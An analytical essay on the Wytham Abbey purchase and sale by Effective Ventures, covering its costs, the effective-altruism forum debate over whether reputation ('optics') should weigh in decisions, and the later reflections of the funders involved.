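EV said that holding on for a better market would have meant "implicitly speculating" on the price, and that it preferred to put its energy and resources into its main work. The numbers support this reasonably well. Another year would have cost about £280,000 in upkeep, plus £240,000 in lost returns if the £6 million could have earned 4% elsewhere. The price would have had to rise by almost 9% in that year to cover both. EV was also poorly placed to own an empty manor house into the 2030s, because it was preparing to close as a charity and in June 2025 had only £62,563 in free reserves, the money it could spend without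 restriction.

Habryka's other suggestion, to keep running workshops until a buyer appeared, deserved more attention. EV had to pay for basic upkeep and leave its capital in the building either way. Based on the accounts, staying open would have cost perhaps £680,000 a year more than staying shut, or about £34,000 an event at 20 events a year, which is towards the lower end of what Zabel said venues cost to hire. The workshops would still have needed a funder, and Open Philanthropy had decided that the events were not worth the full running costs. But once EV had decided to sell and was waiting for an offer, the relevant figure was the extra cost of staying open.

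### What was knowable in 2021

Nobody in the December 2022 discussion seems to have predicted a loss of £9 million. One supporter put the likely loss at about $1 million. A critic mentioned a rumour that EV had already lost millions by buying just before a crash, but called it baseless. It would be unfair to fault Zabel for missing the size of the fall. She had said only that losing most of the money was unlikely, and one bad outcome doesn't prove her wrong.

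The risk of a very bad sale was easier to see. EV was buying a Grade I listed house with few potential buyers, and Zabel's team had wondered at the time whether somebody should look harder at its condition and expected value. EV was also most likely to need to sell when its funders had less money. That might well be a bad time for expensive property too, and EV might not be able to wait for the right buyer.

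If Open Philanthropy had assumed a one-in-five chance of losing £9 million and an expected loss of £2 million otherwise, its overall expected loss would have been £3.4 million. Four years of forgone rent would have raised the cost to £5.8 million, or nearly $8 million. With so much money available in 2021, Open Philanthropy might have paid that anyway. By December 2022, Zabel was saying that her team would want to model the effective cost of a similar grant in more detail, including the chances of resale.

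## Whether appearances should have counted

Cotton-Barratt had expected the abbey to look bad. He wrote in December 2022 that he had felt "a little nervous" about it, but that decisions should depend less on what looks good and more on what is good. That sentence started a long argument about "optics", the forum's word for how a decision looks to outsiders and the consequences of that.

### The case for looking past optics

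One forum user argued that if bad press made a single billionaire 0.1% less likely to get involved in effective altruism, the expected loss would exceed anything EV could save by running its own venue. For a donor who might give $1 billion, the loss comes to $1 million. Neel Nanda replied that some billionaires probably like a movement that ignores its press and does what matters, and that worrying about publicity might have a 0.1% chance of putting them off. The two figures cancel out, and neither had any evidence behind it.

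Nanda also thought the errors would tend in one direction, because people badly want others to like them and so overestimate the harm that criticism does and underestimate the harm of caring less about truth or effectiveness. He thought most simple attempts to include optics would do more harm than good, though he didn't claim that optics were irrelevant. He compared leaving them out to following the rule against killing people for their organs even when it seems like a really good idea at the time. Such a rule is most useful to people whose calculations are likely to mislead them.

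Others worried about honesty. Anna Salamon, in *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021), distinguished protecting one's honour from managing PR. People who protect their honour keep to a fixed standard, such as always paying their debts, and want to be known for it. Those who manage PR have no such standard and instead try to predict what will upset people and avoid saying it, which tends to stop them saying much at all.

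Cotton-Barratt had made a related argument in an earlier post, *Perils of optimizing in social contexts*. Suppose Alice and Bob each study 12 subjects. You happen to learn that Alice got a B+ in chemistry, while Bob brags about his A- in history. Alice may well be the stronger student, because Bob probably picked his best grade. Cotton-Barratt argued that people are right to discount what they hear from somebody who is trying to steer them, and to penalise it slightly more than that to discourage the habit. A charity that chose its projects for how they looked would invite the same discount, since donors who saw a modest office couldn't tell whether the charity was frugal or only wanted to look frugal.

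### Reputation as a consequence

The user freedomandutility replied in *You should factor optics into EV calculations* (2022), where "EV" stands for expected value. The post accepts that optics are hard to predict and that estimates of them are prone to motivated reasoning, but says the same of almost everything effective altruists estimate, apart from the most heavily tested work on global poverty. Optics affect how many people join the movement, what sort of people they are, and whether governments listen to it. Another user found it strange that longtermists in particular would leave out slow and indirect effects.

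A wish to fit in may lead people to overrate optics, but self-interest may just as easily lead them to overrate a lovely conference venue or the time saved by taking Ubers. Anyone who excludes optics because of bias ought to exclude those benefits too. An opponent of considering optics conceded that people could in theory give them less weight, but thought this very hard to get right, whereas "don't overthink optics" is easy to follow. That is true, but the rule "don't buy a manor house" is just as easy to follow.

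Cotton-Barratt and Open Philanthropy chose the risk, but the embarrassment also harmed local organisers and small charities connected with effective altruism, who had no say. In 2024 one commenter guessed that some community builders had lost funding while the abbey was still running, and had then lost time and morale defending it. The usual argument for letting people take bold risks assumes that they bear most of the loss themselves.

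Some critics disliked the word "optics" because it suggested that an irrational public had misunderstood a sound decision. One argued that it is rational to think worse of a charity that spends heavily on itself and cites an analysis it won't show. Cotton-Barratt's story about Bob supports this argument, because readers who couldn't see Cotton-Barratt's calculations had reason to discount his summary. In fairness to Cotton-Barratt, he did report the unflattering grade "mildly money-spending", which Bob would have left out.

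Outsiders got some things wrong. One visitor, who spent two or three days there at an AI workshop, called the abbey a cold stone box with most of its furniture gone, about as comfortable as a student hostel. The turreted building in a popular photograph was the church next door. Forum users also corrected claims that the house was a castle and that Elizabeth I had owned it, when she had only been a guest. Somebody replied that anyone debating the definition of a castle has already lost the argument about optics. That was a fair prediction about newspapers, but the critics' main complaints, about the price and the missing analysis, didn't depend on how comfortable the house was.

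Another user thought the University of Oxford could have bought the same house without controversy. The university doesn't advertise its own goodness, and people expect members of a movement that does to live fairly frugally. So the purchase hurt effective altruists' reputation partly because of what they had said about themselves, which made the direction of the effect easier to foresee than Nanda's example of billionaires suggests. One commenter did argue that a grand house might impress important people. But Cotton-Barratt was nervous before the purchase, and Open Philanthropy had discussed with its communications team how the grant would affect its own reputation.

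The size of the reaction was hard to foresee. In *Thoughts on Wytham Abbey*, written for the group Effective Altruism for Christians, Hautala argued that the FTX scandal had made the purchase look much worse. The timing supports him, since the *New Yorker*'s line about the house had caused no uproar before FTX collapsed.

### The hired halls

One user asked whether anybody would be worried if the charity had found that buying a venue would be cheaper in the long run, but had decided to keep paying for conference halls because the purchase would look bad.

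One person said they would probably stop working with effective altruists if such reasoning became dominant. Another said they would think better of the organisation's competence. A third, who worked in communications, was concerned that the charity might have overestimated the harm, but mainly wanted to know whether it had thought the matter through.

The example is a good argument against always choosing what looks better. A charity that quietly pays extra to seem frugal misleads its donors, who take the hired halls as a sign that it is saving money. But a second charity might say openly that a house would save £100,000 a year and that it expects the damage to its reputation to cost more. That charity deceives nobody, and whether its decision is right depends on the estimates. Salamon's objection applies much more to the first charity than to the second.

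The main case for the abbey was extra workshops, not savings, so EV didn't face quite this choice. A closer parallel would be a charity that gave up some useful workshops to protect its reputation. That is a real sacrifice, and its size depends on how good the workshops are.

An organiser who had run events at the abbey later offered a real version of the example. He said that groups that hire venues get almost no criticism, even when the venues cost more per person per day. If so, groups were getting better publicity for merely appearing thrifty, as Nanda's side had feared. But hiring is also easier to reverse, which might explain some of the difference. An organiser who regrets a hired hall can go elsewhere next time, while EV needed 18 months to get rid of the abbey.

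### When to explain the purchase

Eight months passed between the purchase and Cotton-Barratt's explanation. He said he was "not a fan of trying to create hype" and had planned to post about the project when it was ready to take public applications for events. Zabel said Open Philanthropy typically aimed to publish a grant within three months of its first payment, but had a backlog of older grants, including this one.

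Both reasons are believable, but the delay did some damage. EV must have had most of the money by April 2022, so on the usual schedule Open Philanthropy would have published the grant by July. People could then have read the reasons for the grant before the *New Yorker* profile and well before FTX collapsed. Instead, many first heard of the house from Torres.

A forum user told Cotton-Barratt that it was wrong to wait for criticism before explaining a big decision, because outsiders had noticed this one by chance and might easily miss the next. When a sceptic asked how much staff time such explanations would take, the user guessed that only two to ten decisions a year were important enough to need one. The user lastmistborn suggested regular reports on spending and the reasons for it, perhaps every three to six months. The sceptic answered that a quarterly report would have explained Wytham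 far too late. A report in July 2022 would have been too late to stop the purchase, but it would still have come five months before the row.

The best reply to these demands came from a user who looked up Open Philanthropy's other grants and found 44 of at least $10 million and 399 of at least $1 million. How many of those had the forum debated first? The user compared the abbey with the 399 because they expected EV to lose only about $1 million on resale, but the eventual loss of about $12 million makes the 44 the better comparison. The reply also answered a stronger demand than many critics were making. They only wanted EV to publish its reasons, which another user pointed out Open Philanthropy already did for its grants.

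Consulting people before buying would have been harder. Good properties can sell quickly, and one user doubted that a public debate would have helped, since people would have disagreed and the funders might have bought the house anyway. Neither problem applied once EV owned the house. Somebody who had seen the list of candidate houses thought that announcing the purchase with fanfare before FTX collapsed would have made the publicity worse, but EV could have quietly posted a page explaining its reasons and the costs.

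People had as much reason to want that page whether they distrusted optics or cared about them. Effective altruists ask other charities to show their calculations, so a rule that they show their own is the kind of fixed standard Salamon had in mind.

### How the defenders' views changed

Zabel had already conceded in December 2022 that her team had thought about how the grant would reflect on Open Philanthropy as a funder, but much less about how it would affect the wider movement. She called this a mistake and said she regretted it. As she remembered it, they had thought of the abbey as a resource for people working on existential risk, and had not considered enough how the purchase would sound when its sponsor was a charity then called the Centre for Effective Altruism. She still wanted a high bar for rejecting otherwise solid grants over optics, because that habit is hard to limit and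 can be surprisingly harmful.

In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger (2024), who was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy when it made the grant, said he now thought he should have objected. At the time he saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself, so he felt it wasn't his place to intervene. He had not foreseen that something people could parody as an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt many people who had nothing to do with it.

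Berger was less troubled that the grant no longer met the funding bar. He thought that if a funder's expected money halves, some of its old grants should look worse, and that if none do, it was spending too cautiously before. He also warned that fear for their reputation can leave organisations unable to decide anything, but he wanted a higher bar for projects that might look extravagant at the expense of the communities around them. In the same post, he criticised Open Philanthropy for excessive caution over lead poisoning, where it gathered information for years before starting work in earnest.

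Zabel and Berger described the same oversight. Open Philanthropy had mostly considered the harm to itself, not to the wider movement. Their accounts support the critics more than anything the critics wrote, because both had good reason to defend the grant.

Cotton-Barratt changed his position less. In 2024 a forum user objected to his original sentence, arguing that other people's perceptions partly determine how much good a decision does. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had never meant to exclude publicity. He thought it could influence decisions but shouldn't drive them, so a charity might change course for its image on fairly unimportant matters but should resist doing so on its central aims. He added that he used to find it distasteful to think explicitly about how others saw him or his organisations, and that this had been a mistake.

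His wording in 2022 was compatible with this view, but it is hard to decide what counts as unimportant. He thought Berger's regret was reasonable because Open Philanthropy had regarded the grant as marginal, but at the time he had thought the purchase a "clear-cut good idea". Under his rule, Open Philanthropy could have decided on the basis of publicity, while he, as the proposer, had good reason to go ahead.

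### The dispute over the sale

When EV announced in 2024 that it would close the project, Habryka argued that reputation had driven the decision. He had talked to people involved, and said they showed little curiosity about the abbey's cost-effectiveness compared with its effect on public relations. He doubted that a favourable analysis would have saved it, and feared that critics had learned they could close a project by making enough noise. He asked readers to imagine GiveWell leaving its best charity off its list because it dealt with sanitation, which donors found disgusting.

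One commenter thought the comparison failed because GiveWell exists to give unbiased recommendations, and leaving out the best charity would defeat that purpose. A venue is supposed to help the movement attract money, talent and support, and a bad reputation makes that harder. The commenter would have been much more alarmed if the movement had stopped valuing farmed animals because other people found it odd. Habryka replied that chasing approval distorts incentives just as badly in supporting work, where it is already harder to tell what does good. He may be right in general, but selling the abbey did not require anyone to give up a belief.

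The evaluator at Open Philanthropy then gave a different account, saying that the recommendation to stop funding rested mainly on cost-effectiveness. Publicity was among the ten most important considerations but not the top three. It mattered mostly because some organisations might avoid holding events at the abbey so as not to be associated with it, though some of them were more worried about being linked to effective altruism in general. Even someone indifferent to reputation would have had to count this, because the abbey would host fewer workshops if organisers avoided it.

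This answers Habryka's main charge, as far as outsiders can judge without the figures. It also fits Berger's earlier written explanation that the higher funding bar was the reason for the sale and reputation was the reason he regretted the purchase.

Cotton-Barratt thought that a mildly favourable analysis could well have saved the abbey, because most of the harm to its reputation had probably already happened. The evaluator was less sure. With a better result, the evaluator would have looked harder at the effects on EV and the wider movement and probably found them a moderately strong reason against funding, and might or might not have recommended renewal. Open Philanthropy's leaders or its donors would then have examined a favourable recommendation more closely than usual and been more likely to reject it.

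The evaluator admitted that expecting this probably also affected the review, including how much time to spend looking for ways to rescue the project, such as changing how it worked or finding another use for the house. Publicity could have had that effect wherever it ranked, and the closest question in the review was whether the project would improve.
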